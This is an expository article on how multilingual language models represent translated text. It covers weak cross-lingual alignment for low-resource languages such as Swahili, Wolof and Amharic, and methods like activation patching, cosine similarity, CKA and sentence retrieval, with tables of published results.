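# Weak cross-lingual representation alignment for low-resource languages in language models

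## How one model handles many languages

Cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which a language model forms matching internal representations of texts that mean the same thing in different languages. The term is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. Large language models use one set of parameters to learn from text in dozens or even hundreds of languages, and they appear to represent much of a text's meaning in a form the languages share. Languages with little training text seem to fit this shared form less well. Whether this weaker fit also explains why models do worse in those languages is a harder question.

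### From text to hidden states and back

At each step, a language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. For example, the text could be the sentence *The child is drinking water* or its Swahili translation, *Mtoto anakunywa maji*, each without its last word.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Developers build the vocabulary from letter sequences that are frequent in a sample of text, so a common English word usually gets its own token. *The child is drinking* might take four tokens. The Swahili verb *anakunywa* combines "she or he", the present tense and "drink" in one word. A tokenizer built mostly on English might cut it into *an*, *ak*, *uny* and *wa*, none of which matches a meaningful part of the word.

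The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest. This vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest model, 80 in the largest), and each layer adds something to it. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe the step as a simple sum:

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + u$$

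Here $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are the model's vectors for one token, called hidden states, before and after a given layer. The layer contributes the update $u$, which it computes from the hidden states of the current token and every token before it. The hidden state at the final piece *wa* can therefore carry information about the child as well as the drinking.

The output layer compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. *Water* should get a high probability after the English text, and *maji*, or its first token, should get one after the Swahili text. Nothing in this process marks the two texts as translations of each other. Training rewards only good predictions of the next token, so a model could in principle use separate mechanisms for each language.

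The evidence suggests that a model handles many languages in three stages. Wendler and colleagues described these stages in the largest Llama 2 model as it translated single words into Chinese. In layers 1 to 40, the hidden state gave almost no indication of the next word. They suggest that these layers join word pieces into words and words into larger units. In layers 41 to 70, the hidden state indicated the right concept but was closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, which helped motivate the hypothesis that the model uses English as a pivot. The Chinese word became dominant only in the last ten layers. These layer numbers come from one model and one very simple task, and Wendler and colleagues offer the three stages as a conceptual model that fits their measurements. Later work supports the same general layout. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models Using MoE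 Routers*, Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026) summarise recent findings as shared computation in the middle layers and language-specific structure at both ends. They add that models' use of the shared part varies greatly between languages.

### How researchers established the shared space

If the middle layers hold meaning in a shared form, translations should have similar hidden states there. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) fed 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations to four models and compared the hidden states at the last token of each sentence. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because unrelated sentences can also score high, they subtracted the average score of mismatched pairs. Translations were still more similar than mismatched pairs, most clearly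 in the middle layers. This was also true of BLOOM, whose training data has no dominant language.

Similar vectors could be a by-product of training that doesn't affect the model's output, so Wu and colleagues also tested their effect. They took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at a middle layer and added it to the hidden states of Llama 3 while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The English words shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as Spanish or Chinese trigger words did.

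Activation patching is a more exact intervention. The experimenter runs the model on one input, the source, and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. They then run the model on a different input, the target, replace the hidden state at the corresponding place with the saved one, and run the remaining layers. If the output changes, the copied state caused the change.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this to word translation in the smallest Llama 2. In their running example, the model has to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the source prompt, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the target prompt. They copied the hidden state of the last token from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time, over 200 pairs of prompts. Up to layer 11, the copy made no difference and the model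 output "lemon" in Chinese. Between layers 12 and 16, it output *limone*, the target prompt's concept in the source prompt's output language. From about layer 16 on, it output *libro*, with both concept and language from the source prompt. The hidden state at layer 12 therefore carried the output language but not yet the concept.

This still allows for a model that stores a German "book" and a French "book" separately and has a translation route for every pair of languages. To test that possibility, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept across prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then patched the mean in at the word to be translated. The probability of the correct Chinese word went up, whereas the later layers should have been unable to use the mean if each state were bound to its language. Averaging over different prompts in a single pair of languages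 did not raise the probability, so the improvement is unlikely to have come merely from smoothing out noise. They found the same pattern in six other models.

These results may not extend to Swahili. The concepts tested were simple and had one-word names, and every language in the main experiments has plenty of text on the web. Even German, which made up only 0.17% of Llama 2's training data, accounted for 3.4 billion of its two trillion tokens.

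### What counts as a low-resource language

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviews 150 papers on low-resource languages and finds no agreed definition of the term. Some definitions are based on data and software, others on the number of speakers or experts, on poverty and politics, or on how much say a community has in the technology built for its language.

Researchers most readily cite the classification in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes.

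| Class | Name | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | English, Spanish |

The classes reflect labelled datasets in two catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages. They don't measure how much text in a language the model saw in training, which matters most for hidden states. The classes also predict results only loosely. Joshi and colleagues quote error rates for a system that had to find the translation of an English sentence among many candidates. The rates were 46% for Swahili and 61% for Amharic, both in class 2, but 39% for Kabyle, in class 1.

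Studies of hidden states often define a low-resource language as one with little text in the model's training data. Since developers seldom publish their data, researchers estimate the amount from public collections of web pages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) uses a common set of thresholds, in which a language is high-resource above 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below that. The estimate is rough. Common Crawl assigns each page to its main language with an automatic detector that can identify only 160 languages, so most of the world's languages cannot appear in the count. A developer may also train on a different mix of languages. Yoo and colleagues think it likely that Qwen3, a Chinese model, was trained on more Chinese than the language's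 share of the web implies. Percentages also don't show the absolute amount of text, so word counts are useful where they exist. *FineWeb2* (2025), a cleaned web corpus, lists 589 billion words of Russian and 51 billion of Vietnamese.

Even when data volume is estimated well, the low-resource label also reflects other differences between languages. The most measurable is tokenizer fertility, the number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word of text. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured it on FLORES-200, a set of English sentences from Wikimedia sites with human translations into about 200 languages. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, English takes 1.22 tokens per word. Somide then compared the fertility of the African languages with the average scores of GPT-4o, an older model with the same type of tokenizer, on three tests of knowledge, inference and arithmetic.

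| Language | Script | Tokens per word | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | Latin | 1.64 | 69.1% |
| Wolof | Latin | 1.85 | 37.0% |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.87 | 74.4% |
| Zulu | Latin | 2.75 | 63.2% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 59.3% |

Wolof and Swahili need almost the same number of tokens, but GPT-4o gets twice as many answers right in Swahili. Amharic needs nearly five times as many tokens as Wolof, yet GPT-4o is far more accurate in Amharic. Over 15 languages, Somide found no correlation between the number of tokens and accuracy (r = 0.04), and attributes the gaps in accuracy to the amount of training text. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the amounts. By contrast, *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy fell as fertility (tokens per word) rose in all 50 comparisons across ten models and five subjects, though only 12 of those results remain significant after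 correction for multiple testing. It also notes that languages with little training text tend to have high fertility, so these results cannot show which of the two lowers accuracy.

High fertility has several causes besides scarce data. One is script. Amharic drops from 8.97 tokens per word to 3.04 with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, whose larger vocabulary appears to cover the Ethiopic script much better. Programming details can also raise fertility. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes an English–Nepali tokenizer that stayed near 4.4 tokens per word on Nepali however much Nepali text its developers added, because an inherited rule split words at every vowel sign. Chinese has the highest fertility of the languages compared in *Beyond Fertility* (2025), though it is not a low-resource language. However, tokens per word is a doubtful measure for Chinese because it is written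 without spaces.

Turkish and Bashkir are related, and both build long words out of many parts. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports that six tokenizers produce 3.00 to 3.75 tokens per word for Turkish and 2.92 to 7.80 for Bashkir. This suggests that word structure alone does not explain the high counts for Bashkir with some tokenizers. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of data volume, because Bashkir uses Cyrillic letters and Turkish uses Latin ones. A small language can also need fewer tokens if it is related to a large one. Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, and in Somide's measurements on news text it needs only 3% more tokens per word than English does.

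A study that finds weaker alignment in "low-resource languages" may therefore have found an effect of script or tokenization. Across 31 languages, Yoo and colleagues compared the direction in Qwen3's hidden states that separates its default assistant behaviour from role-playing. The direction resembled the English one less in languages with a smaller share of the web, even after they controlled for tokenizer fertility.

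### Four different failures

For a given model and layer, the question is how much of the meaning that the model encodes in shared form for an English sentence it also encodes for the translation. "Less than it should" can describe quite different states of affairs. Dumas and colleagues write the hidden state of a concept in a given language as a sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$. Adding a strength $a_\ell$ for the concept part and a remainder $e$ gives

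$$h = a_\ell\, z_C + z_\ell + e$$

Real hidden states need not split up this neatly, but the formula keeps the possibilities apart.

A language may be absent from the shared space, with $a_\ell$ near zero. The middle layers might then encode that *Mtoto anakunywa* is Swahili but not represent children or drinking in any way that they also do for the English words. Alternatively, the language may be present but displaced, with a concept part of normal strength and an unusually large $z_\ell$ that puts all Swahili sentences in a separate region. Subtracting the average Swahili hidden state would then bring the translations back together.

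It may also be present but weak. In that case $a_\ell$ is small, so the hidden state leans in the right direction but the remainder $e$ outweighs it. Subtracting an average does little to fix this. Finally, the middle layers may represent the Swahili sentence well while the last layers fail to turn the concept of water into *maji*. Such a model could answer a Swahili question correctly in English but get the same answer wrong in Swahili. The type of failure can also vary within a language, since common words may be well placed and rare ones missing.

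No single measurement distinguishes all four problems. A raw similarity score drops whether the concept is missing, displaced or faint, and it does not detect trouble in the last layers. Sparse dictionaries, which break a hidden state down into a few learned directions, can miss a faint concept and so make it look absent. Patching, which copies a hidden state from one prompt into another, can show that a concept was present. For example, an experimenter might copy the middle-layer state for *maji* (Swahili for "water") into a prompt that translates English into French. If the model outputs *eau*, the Swahili word had reached the shared space in a usable form, and any trouble with writing Swahili must arise later. If it does not, the concept may have been missing, displaced or too faint, and the experiment does not show which.

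## How similar translated sentences look inside the model

Comparing the hidden states of sentences that are translations of each other is simpler than activation patching, which needs a suitable prompt for every word and every language. The comparison requires only translated sentences and access to the model's weights, so researchers can run it on 200 languages at a time. Much of the evidence that low-resource languages fit the shared space poorly comes from these comparisons.

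### The basic experiment

The experimenter takes English sentences and their translations, for example into Swahili, and gives each sentence to the model separately, with no instruction to translate. They save the hidden state of every token at every layer.

A sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, English sentences average 27 tokens and their translations into Guarani, a language of Paraguay, average 51. Experimenters therefore reduce each sentence to one vector per layer, usually by averaging the vectors of its tokens.

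A plain average counts early tokens as much as later ones, even though the hidden states of early tokens represent only the beginning of the sentence. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each token in proportion to its position, so the weights in a four-token sentence are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Wu and colleagues used the last token alone for English and Chinese, but Kargaran and colleagues found this less reliable with Bible verses. They suspect that models have memorised many verses, so the last hidden state mostly encodes the next word of the verse and little of what came before.

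At each layer, the experimenter now has one vector $x_i$ for each English sentence and one vector $y_i$ for its translation.

### Three ways to compare the vectors

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

The score for a language is the average cosine similarity over all its pairs. It does not depend on the lengths of the vectors, and it does not measure how similar $x_i$ is to the translations of other sentences.

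Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the two sets of vectors as wholes. The experimenter subtracts the average English vector from every English vector, does the same for Swahili, and stacks the results as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. The linear version of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

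where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number comes out of comparing $XX^\top$ with $YY^\top$, and this form is easier to interpret. $XX^\top$ lists how similar each English sentence is to every other English sentence, and $YY^\top$ does the same for Swahili. CKA is high, with a maximum of 1, when sentences that lie close together in English also lie close together in Swahili.

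CKA compares how sentences are arranged relative to one another in each language, rather than comparing English vectors directly with Swahili ones. Adding the same vector to every Swahili hidden state, or rotating or rescaling them all together, doesn't change the score. If the Swahili vectors were exact copies of the English ones rotated by 90 degrees, CKA would be 1, but the cosine similarity between each sentence and its translation would be 0. A later layer that had learned to detect the concept of water along a certain direction in English would not detect it along that direction in Swahili. A high CKA therefore shows that the model arranges sentences similarly in both languages, but not that it represents them in a shared form.

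Retrieval measures how often the true translation ranks first. Kargaran and colleagues compute the cosine $c_{ij}$ between the $i$-th Swahili sentence and the $j$-th English one for every combination, and then count the successes:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij},\, c_{ji}\} \right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A Swahili-English pair counts only if each sentence is closer to its translation than to any other sentence in the translation's language. Retrieval doesn't measure the size of the margin, so a margin of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. The result also depends on the other candidate sentences, since it is easier to pick the right sentence out of 100 varied ones than out of 1,000 similar ones.

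### Why the comparison needs shuffled pairs

Hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow range of directions (anisotropy), so even if a sentence and its translation have a cosine similarity of 0.9, two unrelated sentences may score almost as high. Experimenters can check for this by shuffling the pairs and computing the score again, as Wu and colleagues did. The shuffled pairs involve the same languages, scripts and kinds of text as the true pairs and lack only the common meaning, so only the difference between the two scores is evidence that the model represents that meaning in a shared form.

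Kargaran and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity with English for 116 combinations of language and script, once for true translations and once for mismatched pairs. Across languages, the two averages had a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma 1 7B and 0.91 in Llama 1 7B. Languages whose translations looked similar to English were mostly those in which any sentence looked similar to English. A ranking of languages by raw cosine can therefore largely reflect how crowded their hidden states are.

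CKA needs the baseline too, but for a different reason. It can be high even for unrelated data when there are few sentences relative to the vector length. If both matrices contain random numbers, with $n$ sentences and vectors of length $d$, the expected CKA is roughly $d/(d+n)$, which is 0.98 for 100 sentences and vectors of length 4,096. Real hidden states vary mainly along far fewer directions, which reduces the inflation by an amount that depends on the model and layer. The simplest way to measure what remains is to shuffle the rows of one matrix and recompute CKA.

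Retrieval already compares each true pair with mismatched pairs. With $n$ sentence pairs and random cosines, each true pair would have a $1/(2n-1)$ chance of scoring higher than all the mismatched pairs it is compared with, or about 0.5% when $n = 100$. Kargaran and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.00016 that five or more of the 100 would succeed by chance.

### The profile across layers

The similarity between translated sentences usually rises in the first layers, stays high through the middle and drops towards the end. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) measured this on translated exam questions, averaging over tokens and comparing each language with English. In Qwen3 32B, cosine similarity stayed nearly constant from layer 6 to layer 55, at about 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. In BLOOM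 7.1B, it reached 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers but fell as low as 0.42 for Hindi and 0.36 for Arabic in the last layers.

Tamo and colleagues did not subtract a shuffled baseline, so part of this profile could arise because hidden states are more crowded in some layers than in others. Retrieval scores are much less sensitive to crowding and follow a similar pattern. In Llama 1 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Kargaran and colleagues found that scores for a varied set of 20 languages were low in the first layers and higher in the middle ones.

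*LinguaMap* includes no low-resource languages. Kargaran and colleagues found that low-resource languages have lower retrieval scores than high-resource ones across the layers. They also drew a two-dimensional map of the hidden states at layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B. Most languages were mixed together, but those with the lowest retrieval scores formed their own clusters. Such maps distort distances, so the clusters only illustrate the retrieval results.

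Raw cosine similarity can be about as high for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones. Sakajo and colleagues compared English with four high-resource languages (German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian) and three low-resource ones: Guarani, Jinghpaw, which is spoken mainly in Myanmar, and Aranese, a form of Occitan from the Spanish Pyrenees. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the cosine between English sentences and their translations was close to 0.9 for all seven languages. Yet Gemma 3 4B can hardly translate some of them. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, it reached 35 from German into English, 16 from Aranese, 4 from Guarani and 1 from Jinghpaw. Without a comparison with shuffled pairs, the high cosine for Jinghpaw does not show that the model matches Jinghpaw sentences with their translations, because unrelated sentences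 might have scored as high.

### Retrieval scores for 200 languages

Researchers used sentence retrieval to test earlier multilingual models, which were built to encode text rather than continue it. In 2024, Kargaran and colleagues adapted this method to current language models and called their version MEXA. Using 100 sentences from FLORES-200, they computed each language's retrieval score against English at every layer of nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families.

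Their full list of languages gives the score at each model's best layer, multiplied by the model's accuracy on English reading questions. Dividing by that accuracy recovers the share of sentences for which the true translation ranked first in both directions:

| Language | Script | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Latin | 100% | 100% |
| Swahili | Latin | 83% | 98% |
| Hausa | Latin | 66% | 74% |
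| Zulu | Latin | 22% | 60% |
| Wolof | Latin | about 20% | 10% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 16% | 14% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | about 5% | 52% |
| Standard Moroccan Tamazight | Tifinagh | 1% | 0% |

Alignment with English varies greatly, even among low-resource languages. Gemma 2 matches Swahili sentences with their English translations almost as reliably as French ones, but it fails on nine out of ten Wolof sentences. Results for one low-resource language are a poor guide to results for another language or another model. On the same Amharic sentences, Gemma 2 finds about ten times as many correct matches as Llama 3.1 does.

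FLORES-200 contains the same Arabic sentences in both Arabic and Latin script. Llama 3.1 8B matched 98% of them in Arabic script and 27% in Latin script. Grammar and vocabulary can't explain the gap because they are the same in both versions. The most likely reason is that the model has seen very little standard Arabic in Latin script, since people write it in Arabic script. This fits the view that familiarity with the written form matters most, although the two versions also produce different tokens.

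Some of the scores are harder to believe. Llama 2 7B matched about 25% of the Wolof sentences but only about 10% of the Arabic ones and 4 or 5% of the Greek ones. It is very unlikely that Llama 2 was trained on more Wolof than Greek. Kargaran and colleagues note that the least-resourced languages tend to score higher if they use Latin script, and suggest that the tokenizer handles Latin letters better. Names and numbers may also raise these scores. A place name that is the same in Wolof and English produces the same tokens in both sentences, which could be enough to tell the right translation from 99 others. A score of 10 or 20% in a Latin-script language may therefore reflect little shared meaning.

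### How well retrieval predicts benchmark results

Kargaran and colleagues wanted to estimate how well a model works in languages that have no benchmark, so they compared the retrieval scores with accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. One was Belebele, a reading test in 122 combinations of language and script. The other two were machine-translated tests of general knowledge and school science in about 30 languages each. The correlation across languages averaged 0.93 when the retrieval scores came from FLORES-200 sentences and 0.88 when they came from Bible verses, or 0.90 overall. Retrieval scores also correlated more strongly with accuracy than raw cosine similarity did. On Belebele, the correlation for Gemma 1 7B was 0.93 with retrieval and 0.77 with cosine, and for Llama 1 7B it was 0.84 and 0.65.

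Belebele's reading passages and the retrieval score's source material both come from FLORES-200. Alignment and accuracy would also correlate across languages if more training text improved each of them separately.

A second group, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), repeated the comparison on nine models, five of them new, in *From Neurons to Semantics*. They found an average correlation of 0.87 for the MEXA score, with much lower values in some cases. For Qwen 2.5 14B on the same Belebele sentences, the correlation was 0.61 with position-weighted averaging, 0.86 with plain averaging and 0.50 with the last token alone. A weak relationship between retrieval and accuracy in one model may therefore be an artefact of how the experimenter condensed each sentence into a vector.

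Huang and colleagues also tried a different kind of vector. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, units that respond more or less strongly to each token. Instead of hidden states, they recorded which neurons were active, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and averaged these records over the tokens of a sentence. They tested both methods in Llama 3.1 8B on FLORES-200 and on Tatoeba, a collection of mostly short everyday sentences. The table gives the share of sentences matched in both directions:

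| Test set | Languages | Hidden states | Neuron activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | more data | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| FLORES-200 | less data | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Tatoeba | more data | 16.9% | 57.8% |
| Tatoeba | less data | 10.1% | 32.5% |

With hidden states, retrieval scores for the languages with more data drop from 84% to 17% just from switching the test set to Tatoeba. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Tatoeba's many near-identical sentences, which are hard to tell apart. The absolute level of a retrieval score therefore means little unless we know which sentences were tested. Using neuron records instead of hidden states raises the score for these same languages to 58% on Tatoeba. The model did distinguish many of the sentences that retrieval with hidden states confused, so a low score can be a failure of the measurement.

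This explanation accounts for little of the result for low-resource languages on FLORES-200, where using the neuron records raises the score by only about one percentage point. The gap between the two groups of languages stays above 40 points with either method.

English may not be the best point of comparison for every language, since a language can differ greatly from the large European languages inside the model and still share a good deal with a related one. Huang and colleagues computed their neuron score for a few other pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all layers. English and German scored 0.73, French and Punjabi scored 0.29, and Kazakh and Tatar, two related languages in Cyrillic script, scored 0.53.

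### Comparing the structure of sentences

Averaging over tokens discards the relationships between them. Sakajo and colleagues write each token's hidden state as the sentence average plus a deviation, and point out that the cosine similarity between two sentence averages ignores the deviations. Two sentences could therefore have similar averages even though the model organises their words quite differently.

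One study compared the hidden states of English sentences with those of their translations. At a given layer, it measured the distance between the hidden states of every two tokens in a sentence and linked the tokens into a tree with the smallest total distance. It then counted how many tokens would have to be inserted or deleted to turn the English tree into the translation's tree, and divided that count by the number of tokens in the longer sentence. The comparison used only the shapes of the trees, so the tokens did not have to match.

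In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, where the cosine was near 0.9 for every language, the tree distances fell into two groups, with German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian fairly close to English and Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw further away, in that order. In Olmo 3 7B, which was trained mainly on English, the cosine was lower for the three low-resource languages, but the tree distance from English was about the same for all seven. Sakajo and colleagues conclude that multilingual models align the overall meaning of a sentence across languages, while its internal organisation depends on how familiar the language is.

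A simpler possible explanation is the difference in token counts. In Gemma 3, an English sentence has about 27 tokens and its Jinghpaw translation about 55. Turning one tree into the other therefore takes at least 28 insertions, whatever their shapes, which gives a minimum distance of about 0.5 even after dividing by the length of the longer sentence. The minimum is about 0.47 for Guarani, 0.41 for Aranese and 0.23 for German, and the measured distances rank the languages in the same order. Sakajo and colleagues report the extra tokens for low-resource languages in the two multilingual models, which are also the two in which the tree distance separates these languages. The tree distance may therefore mostly reflect tokenization, and comparing sentences with equal numbers of tokens would test this.

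### Similarity while a model reasons

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared languages while models were solving problems, rather than just reading translated sentences. They gave 250 school maths problems in 11 languages to three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer, and made the models reason in the language of the question. They cut the reasoning off at various points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and computed the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and the corresponding hidden state for the same problem in English.

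Languages with plenty of data, including Russian and Chinese, were closer to English than Swahili and Telugu were. This difference could be a side effect of accuracy. Models solve fewer problems in Swahili, and when a model solves a problem in both languages, its hidden states may be similar because they encode the same answer. Liu and colleagues therefore separated the problems a model could solve within ten attempts from those it could not. German stayed close to English in both groups, and Thai was closer when the model succeeded. Swahili stayed further away in both groups and was relatively more similar to the other languages than to English.

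A model can answer correctly in Swahili even when its hidden states look less like the English ones. Wrong answers therefore don't fully explain the distance between the two languages, and closeness to English isn't strictly necessary for success, at least on easy problems.

This evidence is limited because the texts are not translations of each other. The model writes its own reasoning in each language. With the 32B model, the average Swahili text had 20 sentences and the average German one had 12. A cut at 30% may therefore fall at different stages of the solution, and the last token before it may be a different kind of word. Liu and colleagues also did not compare mismatched problems. Some of the distance could come from differences in what the model wrote rather than how it represents Swahili.

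### Overlap between active neurons

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, compared languages by the neurons they activate. They ran 2,000 sentences in each of 15 languages through Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and listed the neurons that were active most often in each language. For each pair of languages, they computed the cosine similarity between the two languages' activation frequencies for the neurons on both lists.

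| Pair | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English | 0.480 | 0.505 |
| Tagalog and English | 0.207 | 0.219 |
| Swahili and Tagalog | 0.299 | 0.371 |
| Swahili and Chinese | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| Swahili and English | 0.000 | 0.029 |

Chinese is unrelated to English and uses a different script, but in both models its representations are far more similar to those of English than Swahili's are. Script and language family therefore cannot explain why Swahili is less similar to English.

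The score of 0.057 for Chinese and Swahili is a cosine between activation frequencies, not the share of neurons the two languages have in common. Frequencies cannot be negative, and every neuron in the comparison is often active in both languages, so no score should be exactly zero. Yet the lowest-scoring pair in each model is at 0.000. Xu and colleagues may have rescaled the scores so that the least similar pair became zero, which would explain this. In that case, 0.057 only places Chinese and Swahili near the bottom of the 105 pairs.

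The measure also cannot show whether a Swahili sentence activates the same neurons as its translation, because it adds up activity over a whole collection of text. Xu and colleagues mention that when a model understands a text poorly, it may activate neurons that respond to unfamiliar or noisy input. Two languages that the model knows badly could then activate the same neurons without any shared meaning. This might be one reason why Swahili scores higher with Tagalog, an unrelated language of the Philippines, than with English.

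### Which failures a low score could indicate

The three measures respond differently to the four failures when an experimenter applies them to the middle layers:

| Failure | Cosine | CKA | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | low | low | low |
| Displaced | low | no change | may fall |
| Weak | low | low | low |
| Trouble only in the last layers | no change | no change | no change |

The entries assume a comparison with shuffled pairs. Without one, even a language that is absent can have a high cosine or CKA.

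A low cosine is thus compatible with three of the four failures, but CKA can help narrow them down. If retrieval is poor but CKA is well above its shuffled baseline, the model arranges the two languages' sentences similarly, and displacement is a good candidate. To check, the experimenter can subtract each language's average vector and repeat the retrieval test. If the translations now match, displacement was the problem. If they still don't, the language's arrangement may be consistent but rotated relative to the English one. For the later layers, this would amount to the language being absent from the shared space.

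No combination of these scores cleanly separates a language the model doesn't represent from one it represents weakly. Wolof's retrieval score in Llama 3.1 8B is about 20%, far above the chance level of 0.5%, so the model encodes something that Wolof sentences share with their translations. It might encode every sentence faintly, just strongly enough to retrieve the right translation for one in five. Or it might encode a fifth of the sentences well, because they contain familiar words or names, and miss the meaning of the rest. The average score is the same in both cases, but the margins would differ. They would be small throughout in the first case, while in the second a few sentences would have large margins and the rest would do no better than mismatched pairs.

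## When distance between languages is not a difference in meaning

A sentence in a displaced language can mean the same as its English translation and still have very different hidden states. The cause is the language offset $z_\ell$, the part of the hidden states that depends on the language. The offset shifts every sentence in a language by roughly the same amount, so it changes the distance between two languages but has little effect on the differences between sentences within each language.

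### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and a model represents the English word "cat" as (2, 0) and "dog" as (0, 2). In a second language, the model adds the offset (0, 3) to the hidden states of both words. In a third, it gives both words the same hidden state, (1, 3).

| Language | "Cat" | "Dog" | Mean | "Cat" minus mean | "Dog" minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
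| Second | (2, 3) | (0, 5) | (1, 4) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Third | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

By cosine similarity, "cat" in the second language is closer to English "dog" (0.83) than to English "cat" (0.55), while its "dog" correctly matches English "dog". A test that picks the closest English word would therefore give this language a score of 50%. The third language would also score 50%, because (1, 3) is closer to English "dog" than to English "cat", whichever word it stands for.

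Centering, which subtracts each language's mean, separates the two cases. In the second language, "cat" and "dog" differ exactly as they do in English, so their centered vectors match the English ones perfectly. In the third, centering leaves only zeros because the model represents both words with the same vector. This is true misalignment, and no later processing of the hidden states can recover the missing distinction.

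The offset caused a wrong match in the second language only because it points in the direction of "dog". Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so an offset can point in a direction separate from those that encode meaning. With a third number in each vector, English "cat" might be (2, 0, 0), "dog" (0, 2, 0) and the offset (0, 0, 3). The cosine between the two words for "cat" is still only 0.55, but the cosine between the second language's "cat" and English "dog" is now 0. A later layer that uses only the first two numbers would work equally well in both languages. An offset can therefore lower similarity scores without making the model perform worse.

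In real models, the offset can be almost as large as a difference in meaning. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) examines 1,500 groups of translated sentences in 18 languages from FLORES+, the successor to FLORES-200. For each sentence, it compares the distance to a translation with the distance to a sentence in the same language with a different meaning. On average, the translation was 85.6% as far away as the unrelated sentence.

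### How researchers found the offset

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) made the first systematic study of centering in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*. They took the idea from Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), who had noticed that subtracting the average difference between two languages' representations improved sentence retrieval. Libovický and colleagues reasoned that features common to nearly all sentences of a language, such as its function words, dominate the mean, while the features that vary from sentence to sentence, which carry most of the meaning, largely cancel out.

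They tested this on models that predict missing words in a text, including XLM-R, which learned from 100 languages. The test set contained 3,000 sentences in Czech, English, French, German, Hindi and Russian. For each sentence, they looked for the closest one in another language:

| Processing of the hidden states | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| Centering | 83.8% | 92.3% |
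| Linear map fitted on translations | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Centering, which corrects only a constant shift between languages, removed about a third of XLM-R's errors. A linear map, which can also rotate and stretch the hidden states, removed nearly all of them. Most of the mismatch between these languages was therefore systematic, but only a small part was a constant shift.

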